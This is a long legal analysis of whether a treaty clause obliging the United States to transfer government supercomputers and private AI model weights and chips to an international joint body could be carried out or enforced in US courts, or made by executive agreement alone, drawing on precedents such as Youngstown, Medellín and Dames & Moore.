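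The Take Care debate would affect the official's decision most if a statute left the use of Lux to the department and the President had given no instructions. If the treaty binds officials, the official must use that discretion to give the joint body its time on Lux. If it does not, the official may weigh the promise against other demands on the machine, such as climate modelling. Barr's advice on the FBI suggests that even an official who shares his view should refer the question upwards before breaking the treaty, since Barr thought such decisions belonged to the President or the Attorney General.

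Statutes on government property are often general, so it may be unclear whether one permits a transfer. Since *Murray v. Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804), courts have tried to read ambiguous statutes to avoid conflict with international law. OLC reasoned similarly in 1980, when it held that the FBI's general powers did not extend to abductions in other countries without their consent. Barr rejected this method for broad statutes that let the executive branch perform its core functions. If the Energy Department followed the older approach, it might read an unclear power to lend equipment as covering loans to the joint body. But the method only helps to choose between possible meanings, so the department could not use it to read a power to lend computers as a power to give them away.

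### Private laboratories

Under limb B, even a president who accepted Henkin's view completely would lack the power to deliver the weights and chips under the treaty alone. The duty to deliver them would fall on him and his officials, but OpenAI and its cloud providers are not part of the government, and a non-self-executing treaty does not bind them. The President would need another law that let him command the companies or take their property.

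Truman faced much the same difficulty in *Youngstown*. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, stressed that the country had commitments under the UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty, and that the President had a duty to carry out the defence programmes that depended on steel. The majority was not persuaded. Jackson wrote that the Take Care Clause must be read together with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from depriving people of property without due process of law. In his view, the President's authority under the clause extends only as far as there is law to execute.

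A president's lawyers would probably answer with *In re Neagle* (1890), on which Barr also relied. The Attorney General had assigned a deputy marshal, David Neagle, to protect a threatened Supreme Court justice, and Neagle shot a man he thought was about to attack. California charged him with murder. The Supreme Court assumed that no statute provided for such a bodyguard but upheld the assignment under the Take Care Clause. It said the President's duty covers obligations "growing out of the Constitution itself, our international relations", and the nature of the government. Barr used this broad reading to find a presidential power to order arrests abroad. Two pages later, he concluded that a non-self-executing treaty imposes no legal duty on the President, without explaining how to reconcile the two positions.

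*Neagle* is weak authority for taking a laboratory's assets. The bodyguard in that case protected a federal judge and took nobody's property, and the Court decided *Youngstown* and *Medellín* later. At most, the case might let the President send marshals to guard a cluster during a lawful handover.

The President would have to rely on the powers he already had. He could buy computing time if Congress had appropriated money for it, ask the companies to give the joint body copies of their models, and send Congress a bill to cover the rest. If Congress rejected the bill, he would have done all that the Take Care Clause could require of him, but the United States would still be in breach of the treaty.

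## Who could force a transfer, and what if Congress refuses?

Suppose the treaty is in force, the delivery date has passed, and Lux is still running the Energy Department's work. Anyone who wants a federal court to order the transfer needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would repair. The plaintiff also needs a cause of action, meaning a legal basis for suing. Because the defendant is the US government, Congress must have waived sovereign immunity, the government's protection from suits it has not agreed to. And the dispute must not be a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President.

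### Why a self-executing treaty is not enough

A self-executing treaty gives judges a rule to apply, but it does not necessarily give anyone the right to sue. Hathaway, McElroy and Solow, in *International Law at a Crossroads*, distinguish three issues that older cases treated as one: whether a treaty is domestic law, whether it gives an individual a right, and whether that individual can sue over a violation. They count at least 22 cases between 1790 and 1947 in which the Supreme Court let private parties sue on treaty rights concerning contracts, property, detention or carrying on a trade. English courts had always protected such rights, so the justices assumed that the right to sue came with them.

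The American company McKesson lost the benefit of that assumption in 2008. It claimed that Iran had violated a treaty with the United States by taking McKesson's share of an Iranian dairy company after the 1979 revolution. The D.C. Circuit held in 2001 that McKesson could sue under the treaty, but reversed itself after *Medellín*. As Hathaway and colleagues explain, the judges still considered the treaty self-executing and accepted that it promised compensation. They ruled that McKesson could not sue under the treaty because it did not specify how owners could obtain the money. McKesson eventually won by relying on Iranian law for its right to sue.

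The D.C. Circuit relied on a presumption, mentioned in a footnote to the Supreme Court's *Medellín* opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), that international agreements "generally do not create private rights" or a right to sue. The Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Treaties in the Federal Courts* notes that the footnote was not part of the Court's holding, although lower courts cite it widely.

Drafters can overcome the presumption by writing a judicial remedy into the treaty. The Warsaw Convention on air travel, for example, specifies where passengers may bring an "action for damages". In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court confirmed that judges must apply a judicial remedy that a treaty provides. Limb A of the model clause provides none. The negotiators could add a provision letting the joint body enforce the article in each party's courts, but that might not be enough against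 the US government, because the Supreme Court expects a waiver of the government's immunity to appear in a statute.

### The joint body as plaintiff

The joint body would have the best claim, since the United States would owe the machines to it. The U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations* lets such bodies own property and "institute legal proceedings", but only if the President has designated them, and he can withdraw the privileges later. A president who refused to deliver Lux could therefore make it harder for the joint body to sue, unless the treaty gave the body legal capacity, as the UN Charter does for the UN.

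The closest precedent is *Balfour, Guthrie & Co. v. United States* (1950), in which the UN sued the US government over lost and damaged cargo. In 1947, the UN's children's fund had shipped powdered milk to Italy and Greece on a ship the government owned, and some of it never arrived or arrived damaged. Judge Louis Goodman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the UN's power to bring proceedings did not waive the government's immunity. However, Congress had already let cargo owners sue over the government's merchant ships, and the UN could use that waiver like any other shipper. Goodman also stressed that the claim had "no political overtones", whereas a claim to a federal supercomputer would clearly have them.

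The most likely waiver for the joint body is in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act. It allows suits that seek an order against an agency, but not suits for money, and lets courts compel action that the agency has "unlawfully withheld". Courts can do this only if the law requires a specific act, so a self-executing annex that listed Lux and a delivery date would give the joint body a serious argument. A claim for the machine's value would probably fail, because the federal court that hears most large money claims against the government generally has no jurisdiction over claims that depend on a treaty.

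### Another government as plaintiff

A country that had delivered its own clusters would have suffered a real loss, but American judges are wary of suits between governments. In 2014, the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued the United States over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The Marshall Islands asked a federal court to declare the United States in breach and order it to call negotiations within a year.

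In *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It found Article VI too vague, and too dependent on future diplomacy, to be self-executing. No court order could therefore repair the islands' injury, so the islands lacked standing. The court also held that when and how to negotiate were political questions. It rejected the islands' argument, which the trial judge had accepted, that self-execution did not matter when one treaty party sued another.

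Limb A is far more definite than Article VI. A judge could tell whether a listed machine had arrived and would not have to supervise any diplomacy. But the Ninth Circuit cited Vázquez's suggestion that judges might have to refuse a claim that an arms control treaty requires the United States to dismantle weapons, even if the treaty is precise. Government lawyers would no doubt compare advanced AI chips to weapons. The comparison is weaker for Lux, which scientists use for research, than for a cluster that trains military systems.

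Paraguay and Germany met other obstacles when they tried to stop executions of their citizens. In *Breard v. Greene* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the consular convention did not clearly entitle a foreign country to sue to overturn a conviction. A year later, in *Federal Republic of Germany v. United States*, the Court noted that the US government had apparently not waived its immunity. Both cases offer little encouragement to a foreign government, though they are weaker guides than fully argued decisions because the Court decided them in great haste, on or near the day of an execution.

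### Members of Congress and private citizens

A senator who had voted for the treaty could not sue merely because the President was ignoring it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation*, lower courts are generally unwilling to let individual members sue over an injury to their whole chamber. The recognised exception is for illegal action that has "nullified" their votes. The senator could argue that failing to transfer the assets nullified the vote for the treaty, but that argument is weak because the treaty would still be in force.

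Members of Congress do better in court when they can rely on a right of their own. An appropriations law lets them visit immigration detention centres unannounced. Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026) reports that 13 House members used that law to win an interim ruling against a seven-day notice rule. The administration appealed. Congress could similarly give its members a right to inspect clusters due for transfer, though not a right to have them delivered.

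Private citizens have the weakest case. Courthouse News Service's *Minnesotans can't challenge Israel aid* (2026) reports that a federal court found that residents had not plausibly shown a direct personal injury, and so dismissed their claim that military aid to Israel violated the Constitution and treaties. A scientist promised time on the joint body's machines would have a more personal complaint, but limb A gives scientists no rights.

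The table assumes that limb A is self-executing and lists each machine with a delivery date.

| Plaintiff | Standing | Cause of action | Immunity and political question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint body | Strong: it has not received its machines | Arguable under the Administrative Procedure Act | A waiver is arguable; the political question is a serious risk |
| Another treaty party | Arguable, especially if it has delivered its own share | Doubtful without express words in the treaty | The same problems, with more diplomatic sensitivity |
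| Member of Congress | Very weak | None in the treaty | Courts would probably dismiss the case before reaching these |
| Private citizen | Very weak without a personal loss | None in the treaty | Courts would probably dismiss the case before reaching these |

### A company that wants to stop a transfer

If the President sent officials to take a laboratory's weights and chips under limb B without statutory authority, the company's injury would be obvious, and it would not need the treaty to give it a right to sue. Courts have long heard suits to stop officials from acting without legal authority, and immunity is seldom a serious obstacle to them. The steel companies brought such a suit in *Youngstown*, and the Supreme Court ruled for them less than eight weeks after Truman's order.

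The political question doctrine is also less of a problem, because the judge would only have to decide whether a statute or the Constitution gave the President the power he was using, not whether the United States should keep its promise. The company would need to act quickly, because although officials can return chips, no American court can be sure of getting back every copy of the weights once officials have sent one abroad.

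A plaintiff who could stop an unauthorised transfer of the government's own machines would be much harder to find. In September 2026, the Supreme Court let work continue on President Trump's White House ballroom because the preservation group that had sued probably lacked standing. The justices did not decide whether the project was legal. The New Republic's *The Legal Wreckage of the Supreme Court’s Ballroom Follies*, an opinion article, argues that the project was illegal because a statute forbids building on federal property in Washington without Congress's express authority. AMD and the paying users could sue over their own rights in Lux, but if the government owned a machine and was its only user, nobody might have standing to challenge the transfer.

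### When Congress passes a later law

Even if the joint body could sue, Congress could defeat the claim by changing the law. In the *Head Money Cases* (1884), shipping companies argued that a federal charge of fifty cents for each foreign passenger they brought to the United States violated several treaties. The Supreme Court upheld the charge, explaining that a treaty ranks no higher than a statute in domestic law, so Congress can override it. Enforcement between countries depends on "the interest and the honor" of their governments, and the Court wrote that judges "can give no redress" if those fail.

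*Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) concerned a treaty with the Dominican Republic and a later tariff act. The Supreme Court held that when a statute and a treaty conflict, the later one controls, provided that the treaty is self-executing. A non-self-executing treaty gives courts no competing rule to apply, so it cannot override a statute.

When a statute seems to conflict with an earlier treaty, judges first look for a way to avoid the conflict. A treaty of 1880 let Chinese labourers already living in the United States leave and return. Congress later made a certificate the only acceptable proof of that right, but a labourer named Chew Heong had left before certificates existed. The Supreme Court interpreted the law as not applying to him. In 1888, Congress cancelled all the certificates and expressly rejected the treaty, and the next year the Court enforced the new law against a labourer who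 held a certificate.

In theory, the last-in-time rule also lets a new treaty override an old statute. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Supreme Court has applied it that way only once, in *Cook v. United States* (1933), a case about a British ship the Coast Guard had seized with undeclared liquor aboard. The government's lawyer had asked for that result. The joint body could not count on similar help if the administration opposed the transfer.

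Congress could end the Secretary of Energy's domestic duty under limb A by prohibiting the transfer "notwithstanding" the treaty. But the President could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of each house. Limbs B, C and D depend on new legislation, so opponents could block them by keeping it from passing. Making limb A self-executing would therefore shift the burden of passing legislation from the treaty's supporters to its opponents. If ownership of Lux had already passed to the joint body, a later ban would not clearly reverse that, although the ban could keep the machine in Tennessee.

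A spending ban is often easier to pass, because Congress can attach it to a budget bill that the President needs. But it must cover every source of money. Roll Call reports that in the dispute over detention centres, the administration argued it could ignore the right to unannounced visits because it was using money from a different law. The judge disagreed, partly because the evidence showed that ordinary appropriations had paid for the policy. A ban on using "any funds" to move a cluster would leave less room for that argument.

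Such a ban has already caused the United States to fall behind on its dues to an international body. Laws from 1990 and 1994 forbid American funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States stopped paying but remained a member. In 2013 it lost its vote in the agency's general conference because of the unpaid dues.

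### The Jay Treaty and the House's freedom to refuse

Congress can also block a treaty by refusing to fund it, a power the House claimed in the Jay Treaty dispute of 1796. James Madison and Albert Gallatin led the members who wanted the House to have complete discretion over the money. Supporters of the treaty said it was already the law of the land. If Madison and Gallatin were wrong, the President and the Senate could commit the Treasury to any sum, and the House would have to approve it.

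The House voted to carry out the treaty by only 51 to 48. Its resolution asserting its discretion also disclaimed any part in making treaties. Britain got the treaty it had signed, and the House established its claim to discretion without having to break an international promise.

According to Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land*, the House's discretion over spending became settled practice, and the House won a similar role over tariffs after an 1815 convention with Britain reduced duties. Many senators thought an existing law already allowed the reduction, most House members wanted a new one, and the two chambers passed a compromise. Having this discretion does not mean that the House often refuses. When it approved the $7.2 million for Alaska in July 1868, the payment was already late and American officials had controlled the territory for nine months. If the joint body took delivery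 of American clusters before Congress had funded limb C, the House might face similar pressure to pay.

### What the United States would still owe

None of this would release the United States from its obligation under international law, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. The executive branch generally accepts the convention as customary law, but Mulligan cites a witness who told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate disagreed in important respects. Article 46 makes a narrow exception when a state's consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who can make treaties. That exception would not apply here, because the President and the Senate plainly can promise a transfer, even if they need Congress to carry it out.

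Under the law of state responsibility, the acts of every branch of government count as acts of the state. If Congress refused, the United States would therefore have broken its promise, even if the President had tried to comply. It would have to perform the promise if it still could, and repair the damage. For limb A, compensation might be the price of renting equivalent computing time. Unique model weights would be much harder to value. The other parties could also take proportionate countermeasures, such as withholding benefits they owed the United States.

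The other countries in the treaty could take the dispute to the ICJ only if the United States had agreed to the court's jurisdiction, for instance in the AI treaty itself. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985. The joint body could not bring the case, since only states can be parties. A judgment might also change little. After the ICJ held in 1986 that the United States owed Nicaragua reparations, the President decided not to comply.

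Mexico had a similar experience after *Medellín*. In June 2008, it returned to the ICJ and asked for an interpretation of the *Avena* judgment. The court could still interpret its judgment even though the United States had withdrawn from the protocol that had given it jurisdiction in the original case. In July, the ICJ ordered the United States to take all necessary measures to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other Mexicans while the request was pending, unless they had received the review that *Avena* required. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August.

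On 19 January 2009, the ICJ ruled unanimously that the execution had breached its order. It reaffirmed that the United States still had to provide review for the other prisoners named in *Avena*, and that obstacles in domestic law did not excuse noncompliance. But the court declined to order guarantees against another breach. It also observed that *Avena* did not require American courts to give it direct effect, since the United States could choose how to comply.

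Congress could have supplied the missing law. In July 2011, the Senate had a bill before it that would have given foreign prisoners on death row a hearing on violations of their consular rights. Texas was then preparing to execute Humberto Leal García, another of the prisoners named in *Avena*. The Obama administration asked the Supreme Court to delay the execution so that Congress could consider the bill. The justices refused by five votes to four, because they had to apply the law as it stood, and Texas executed him that evening. Congress never passed the bill.

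## Could the President make the transfer by executive agreement alone?

A president who could not get the model clause through the Senate or Congress might sign it as a sole executive agreement. Presidents have made such agreements since the eighteenth century, and the Supreme Court has enforced some of them. Two of those precedents, which involved Russian money in New York and Iranian assets in American banks, superficially resemble a transfer of AI assets.

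### Russian money in New York

In 1918, the Soviet government dissolved the Petrograd Metal Works and nationalised its property, including money the company had deposited with August Belmont, a private banker in New York. The United States recognised the Soviet government only in November 1933. As part of that settlement, the Soviet Union assigned its claims against Americans to the US government, in an exchange of letters known as the Litvinov Assignment. The US government then demanded the deposit from Belmont's executors, who refused to pay. Lower courts sided with the executors, reasoning that a judgment for the government would complete the confiscation and so violate New York's public policy.

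In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court let the government's claim go ahead. Justice George Sutherland treated recognition, diplomatic relations and the assignment as a single transaction, which the President could make without the Senate. New York's policy could not obstruct it. Under the Supremacy Clause, treaties override state policy, and Sutherland applied the same rule to other international agreements because he thought all power over foreign affairs belongs to the national government.

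The executors also relied on the constitutional ban on taking private property without compensation. Sutherland replied that the Constitution does not protect foreign companies from their own governments. Belmont's estate was only holding the money, so as far as the Court knew, only the Russian company had lost anything. Sutherland left open what would happen if an American turned out to have a claim to the deposit. Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He thought the United States had simply acquired the Soviet government's rights, and he saw no sign in the letters that the President had meant to change New York's law.

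*United States v. Pink* (1942) concerned the New York branch of a Russian insurance company. According to Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements*, the company argued that Soviet decrees could not reach property in New York. Justice William Douglas rejected the argument and held that state law must yield to an international agreement as it must to a treaty. He described settling claims that stand in the way of recognition as a "modest implied power" of the President. Many in Congress disagreed, and the decision contributed to an unsuccessful campaign in the 1950s for the Bricker Amendment, a constitutional amendment that would have let Congress regulate all executive agreements.

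These cases would be of limited help to the joint body. President Franklin Roosevelt was collecting property for the United States, not giving any away, and the property had belonged to foreign companies. He was also recognising a foreign government, which the Constitution lets a president do alone.

### Iran's frozen assets

On 4 November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on foreign threats, and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Under Treasury regulations, an attachment of that property (a court order holding it as security for a possible judgment) was invalid without a licence. The Treasury licensed attachments but kept the power to revoke the licences at any time.

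An American company, Dames & Moore, made use of this. It had studied sites for a planned nuclear power plant in Iran and said that Iran's Atomic Energy Organization owed it about $3.4 million. It sued in December 1979, and a federal court in California attached property of several Iranian banks.

The United States and Iran reached an agreement through Algeria on 19 January 1981, and Iran released the hostages the next day. The United States promised to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran, cancel the attachments, and bring about the transfer of Iranian assets in American banks by 19 July. Americans could take their claims to a new Iran–United States Claims Tribunal. One billion dollars of the assets would go into an account at the Bank of England to pay the tribunal's awards.

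Carter carried out his side with executive orders on the day of the agreement. He told the banks to send the assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and he nullified any interest that non-Iranians had acquired in them since the freeze. In February, President Ronald Reagan confirmed those orders and suspended every claim that the tribunal could hear. By then, Dames & Moore had won its case against Iran but could not collect. It sued Donald Regan, the Treasury Secretary, arguing that the two presidents had exceeded their powers.

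In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the Supreme Court heard argument on 24 June 1981 and ruled for the government on 2 July, just over two weeks before Iran could have declared a breach. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, found a different legal basis for each of the two things the presidents had done.

IEEPA authorized Carter to move the assets and cancel the attachments. In an emergency, the act lets a president "compel" or "nullify" transfers of property in which a foreign country has an interest. The company argued that he could only freeze the property or release it, but Rehnquist answered that this reading would deprive the statute's words of meaning. It would also let private creditors tie up assets that a freeze is meant to preserve for the President to bargain with. Because Carter acted with Congress's express authority, his power was at its greatest under the *Youngstown*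 scheme. Rehnquist did accept that IEEPA lets the President direct where foreign property goes but does not let him take title to it, a limit that matters for AI assets.

The suspension of claims was harder to justify. IEEPA did not cover lawsuits for breach of contract, because such a suit establishes what a defendant owes and is not a transaction in the defendant's property. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which tells the President to use means short of war to free Americans whom a foreign government has wrongly imprisoned. Rehnquist doubted that the Act applied, because Congress had passed it to deal with a different problem, countries that refused to accept that their former subjects had become Americans.

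He upheld the suspension anyway, mainly because Congress had accepted similar settlements. Presidents had long given up Americans' claims against foreign governments in return for a lump sum or arbitration. Nelson, in *From Muddled to Medellín*, describes one of the first, in 1799, when President John Adams accepted 20,000 florins from the Dutch for the cargo of a captured American schooner. Presidents had made at least ten such settlements since 1952, including one with China for $80 million. In 1949, Congress had created a commission to distribute the proceeds of such settlements, and it had amended the law several times since without questioning the President's power to make them. It had also held hearings on the Iran agreement and had not objected.

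Inferring consent from silence is risky, because Congress often fails to act for reasons unrelated to approval. Rehnquist had stronger evidence than silence, because Congress had passed laws that made sense only if presidents could settle claims. He also noted that the claimants received something in exchange, since the tribunal might well pay them.

Rehnquist repeatedly limited the ruling and denied that the President has a general power to settle claims. The Court upheld this settlement because it was necessary to resolve a major dispute with another country and because Congress had acquiesced.

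### Compensation

Dames & Moore also argued that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation. The Supreme Court rejected this claim for the attachments. The Treasury could always revoke the licence that allowed them, so the company's interest in them was never secure enough to require compensation.

For the suspended claims, the Court postponed the question because nobody yet knew what the tribunal would award. But it confirmed that the company could sue the United States in the Court of Claims if it suffered a loss that amounted to a taking. A statute generally bars that court from hearing claims that depend on a treaty, but the government conceded that the statute would not apply, and the Court agreed.

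The right to sue did not guarantee later claimants compensation. The former hostages had lost their claims against Iran under the agreement, and they sought compensation from the US government. In *Belk v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most such claims, rejected their claim, partly because the agreement had secured their freedom.

### How later courts have read the case

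The First Circuit upheld the Iran orders shortly before the Supreme Court did, but it warned that a general presidential power to settle claims would be enormous in an age of international trade. Rehnquist quoted the warning with approval. Still, a valid executive agreement can survive an ambiguous later statute, much as a treaty can. In *Roeder v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), former hostages had sued Iran again, and Congress had passed amendments that referred to their case. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the suit because Congress had not clearly said that it was overriding the agreement.

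The Supreme Court's most generous ruling on executive agreements came in the same year. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi*, insurers challenged a California law that made them disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. President Bill Clinton had made agreements with European governments to handle Holocaust-era claims through a voluntary process. Although these did not prohibit state laws of this kind, the Court struck the California law down by five votes to four because it clearly conflicted with the policy behind the agreements. According to Justia, the Court said that valid executive agreements can override state law, as treaties can. An agreement to transfer assets to the joint body would have this effect only if it were valid, and in *Garamendi* the Court assumed that the President had authority to settle claims.

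*Medellín* stopped this line of cases from growing. President George W. Bush's lawyers cited the cases to support his memorandum to the state courts. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the cases involve "a narrow set of circumstances", agreements that settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or nationals, and that they rest on two centuries of practice that Congress knew about and accepted. Bush's own lawyers had called the memorandum unprecedented. Nelson thinks the decision put welcome limits on a confused body of law. Roberts did not say what other subjects a sole executive agreement might cover, but a president who relies on past practice now has to show that it closely resembles what he wants to do.

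The Supreme Court most recently discussed *Dames & Moore* in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about tariffs. President Donald Trump had imposed them on goods from nearly every country under IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that "regulate" does not include a power to tax. The government had cited *Dames & Moore* as an example of a broad reading of the act. Roberts, writing for all six on this point, called the older case "exceedingly narrow" and listed five passages in which Rehnquist had said much the same. He added that the case supported a strict reading, because Rehnquist had refused to stretch IEEPA to cover the suspended claims.

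The ruling did not overrule any part of *Dames & Moore*, so a president can still move frozen foreign assets under IEEPA and settle claims as before. The Supreme Court did not discuss sole executive agreements, since Trump had not relied on one. It declined to define everything a president may do when regulating imports.

The six justices disagreed about method. Roberts and two others applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president needs clear authority from Congress before he uses a power of great economic or political importance. They saw no exception for emergencies, or for tariffs merely because tariffs affect foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. A president who claimed that a general phrase in an old statute let him transfer the country's leading AI laboratories would probably face both objections.

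### A deal about potatoes

The Iran agreement worked partly because no statute stood in its way. A case about Canadian potatoes shows what can happen when one does.

In 1948, the US government was buying surplus potatoes from American farmers to keep prices up, and cheap Canadian imports threatened to make this more expensive. The Acting Secretary of State and the Canadian ambassador agreed by letter that Canada would let exporters ship seed potatoes only if the American buyer promised not to sell them as food, and that the United States would not impose quotas. Guy W. Capps, Inc., a Virginia company, bought more than 48,000 sacks and said they were for planting in Florida and Georgia. It then sold them to an arm of a grocery chain. The government sued the company for what it had to spend on additional American potatoes.

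In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), the Fourth Circuit ruled against the government, although the judges thought the company had broken its promise. Congress had already set a procedure for restricting farm imports that undermined the price programme. The Tariff Commission had to investigate and hold a hearing, and the President then had to make findings and issue a proclamation. Neither had taken these steps. Chief Judge John Parker held that the President could not avoid the procedure by arranging for Canada to restrict the trade instead, even if the arrangement was better policy. Because the agreement was void, the government could not enforce a contract that depended on it.

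Parker also wrote that the power to regulate foreign commerce belongs to Congress, not to the President. He left open what a president might do by trade agreement if Congress had not acted. The Supreme Court affirmed in 1955 solely because the evidence did not prove a breach of contract, without ruling on Parker's reasoning.

That makes *Capps* a weaker authority than lawyers sometimes suggest. It comes from one appeals court, whose territory includes the data centres of northern Virginia but not Lux in Tennessee. Its central point is that when Congress has opposed an act, calling it an international agreement does not add to the President's powers. That point is still hard to dispute, because it follows from *Youngstown*.

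### Fifty destroyers

The closest a president has come to transferring strategic assets by executive agreement alone was in September 1940. Britain was fighting Germany and short of warships, so Franklin Roosevelt gave it fifty old destroyers in return for 99-year leases on sites for naval and air bases, mostly in the Caribbean. He did not ask the Senate or the House to approve the exchange.

His legal justification was an opinion of 27 August 1940 by the Attorney General, Robert Jackson, who later wrote the influential concurrence in *Youngstown*. Jackson considered the bases and the ships separately. For the bases, he relied on the President's own powers over foreign relations and as commander in chief. He reasoned that the United States was only gaining something, and that the deal did not commit Congress to spending money or to any other future action. He acknowledged that presidents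 customarily submit to the Senate agreements that make such commitments.

Jackson looked for statutory authority to transfer the ships. An 1883 law on selling naval vessels let the President depart from the usual procedure if he did so in writing. A June 1940 law prohibited the disposal of military equipment unless the head of the service concerned certified that it was not essential to national defence. Jackson inferred from this condition that Congress accepted disposals that met it. He advised that the navy's chief could consider the value of the new bases and certify the destroyers if the exchange as a whole made the country safer.

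Britain also wanted some small torpedo boats that the United States was building. Jackson advised that the United States could not send them, because a 1917 law made it illegal to send out ships built for delivery to a country at war. The final exchange did not include them.

His argument about the June 1940 law was the weakest part of the opinion. Congress had passed that law to restrain transfers to Britain, and a restriction on disposing of property does not readily imply permission to dispose of it. No court reviewed the exchange. In March 1941, Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which gave the President express power to supply allies, so he no longer had to infer that power from other laws.

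The opinion is a discouraging precedent for the joint body. Roosevelt was preparing for a possible war, and the property was naval vessels, which are as close to a commander in chief's concerns as any federal property. Even so, his Attorney General did not claim that the President could give the ships away on his constitutional authority alone.

### The dispute over the President's power

The Constitution does not mention sole executive agreements. Nearly all scholars accept that presidents may make some of them, but they disagree about which ones and what domestic effect they have. Henkin, the treatise writer, observed that some agreements need the Senate's consent and some do not, but "neither Justice Sutherland nor anyone else has told us which are which".

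Nelson sorts the scholars into two camps. Those she calls federalists, who include Michael Ramsey and Bradford Clark, start from Article I, which bans states from making any "Treaty" but lets them make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. The framers therefore knew of lesser agreements, which these scholars think a president can use for minor or short-term commitments. The Supremacy Clause does not mention such agreements, so on this view one that the Senate has not approved cannot override state law. *Belmont*, *Pink* and *Garamendi* all contradict that conclusion, although it has better support in the Constitution's text than Sutherland's argument did.

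Those she calls nationalists, including Henkin, derive the power from Article II, which gives the President the executive power, command of the armed forces, authority to receive ambassadors and the duty to execute the laws. In their view, he can make any agreement he needs to use one of these powers, and it has the force of law.

The first camp would require a treaty for a permanent transfer of AI assets because the commitment is far too important for an executive agreement. The second would ask which of the President's own powers covers disposing of federal computers or private software, and it would be hard to name one. The scholars' disagreement therefore matters less for limbs A and B than for, say, a promise to exchange information about AI incidents.

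Early presidents were cautious about strategic matters. In 1817, James Monroe's government agreed with Britain to limit warships on the Great Lakes. Monroe had meant to act on his authority as commander in chief, but in 1818 he asked the Senate whether he needed its consent, and the Senate gave it. According to Nelson, presidents made only 27 executive agreements of any kind in the country's first fifty years, and nearly 15,000 in the fifty years before she wrote in 2009. Most of the modern agreements are backed by a statute, and only about 5% have rested on the President's authority alone.

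Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, is less concerned about sole executive agreements than about agreements that Congress authorised in advance in vague terms and then ignored. She estimates that the latter make up about 80% of the country's international commitments. She believes that strict legal limits already apply to sole executive agreements, and that President George W. Bush clearly exceeded them in a security agreement with Iraq. She also doubts that being able to act without Congress helps a president negotiate, because other governments may press harder for concessions if they know he can make them alone. In talks about AI assets, a president who needed a statute could credibly refuse to give up more than Congress would accept.

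The executive branch takes a broader view than Hathaway. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) examines the legal grounds that the State Department has recently reported for agreements. The department cited Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, an agreement on American forces in Ecuador, and an agreement with Ukraine that set up a joint reconstruction investment fund. Each time, it cited the President's "conduct of foreign relations", and sometimes his command of the armed forces, without further explanation. The words "conduct of foreign relations" do not appear in Article II, and courts have said little about what such a power includes. The investment fund shows that the department uses sole agreements for more than claims and military matters. But signing an agreement on this basis does not prove that a court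 would let it change who owns American property.

### The duty to tell Congress

The department reports these grounds because of the Case-Zablocki Act. Congress passed it in 1972, when members feared that presidents were making commitments without their knowledge. The original act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of an executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect.

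A 2022 amendment made the duty much stricter. The Secretary must now report every month on the agreements the United States signed or finalised in the previous month, including any not yet in force. The Secretary must also identify the legal authority for each, down to the section of a statute where possible, and explain any reliance on Article II. The department must publish this information within 120 days after an agreement takes effect.

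The amendment also covers non-binding arrangements if they could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about them in writing. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this rule to request the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the Secretary later supplied them. The amendment exempts non-binding arrangements that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exemption could cover an informal understanding to share a military AI cluster, but not a binding agreement to transfer one.

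Congress would therefore learn of a sole executive agreement on AI assets soon after the President signed it, and perhaps before any transfer began. The act does not require Congress to approve the agreement, and reporting it does not make it lawful. But early notice gives members time to prohibit a transfer or withhold money. It also makes their reaction better evidence of whether Congress accepts the agreement. If Congress protested at once, the President could hardly claim, as Reagan's lawyers did in 1981, that it had acquiesced.

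Other governments also have reason to care about the reports. Before signing, a treaty partner's negotiator could ask the State Department which authority it intended to cite for handing over Lux. If the answer was only Article II, the partner would be wise to ask for a statute.

### Limb A: giving away Lux

If the President signed the model clause alone and ordered the Energy Department to deliver Lux, *Edwards v. Carter*, the Panama Canal case, would not support him. The majority relied partly on the protection provided by the Senate's two-thirds vote, which a sole executive agreement lacks.

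*Belmont* and *Garamendi* would not help either, because they concern conflicts with state law, and the obstacle here is federal law. No Supreme Court decision lets the President override a federal statute by signing an agreement with a foreign country.

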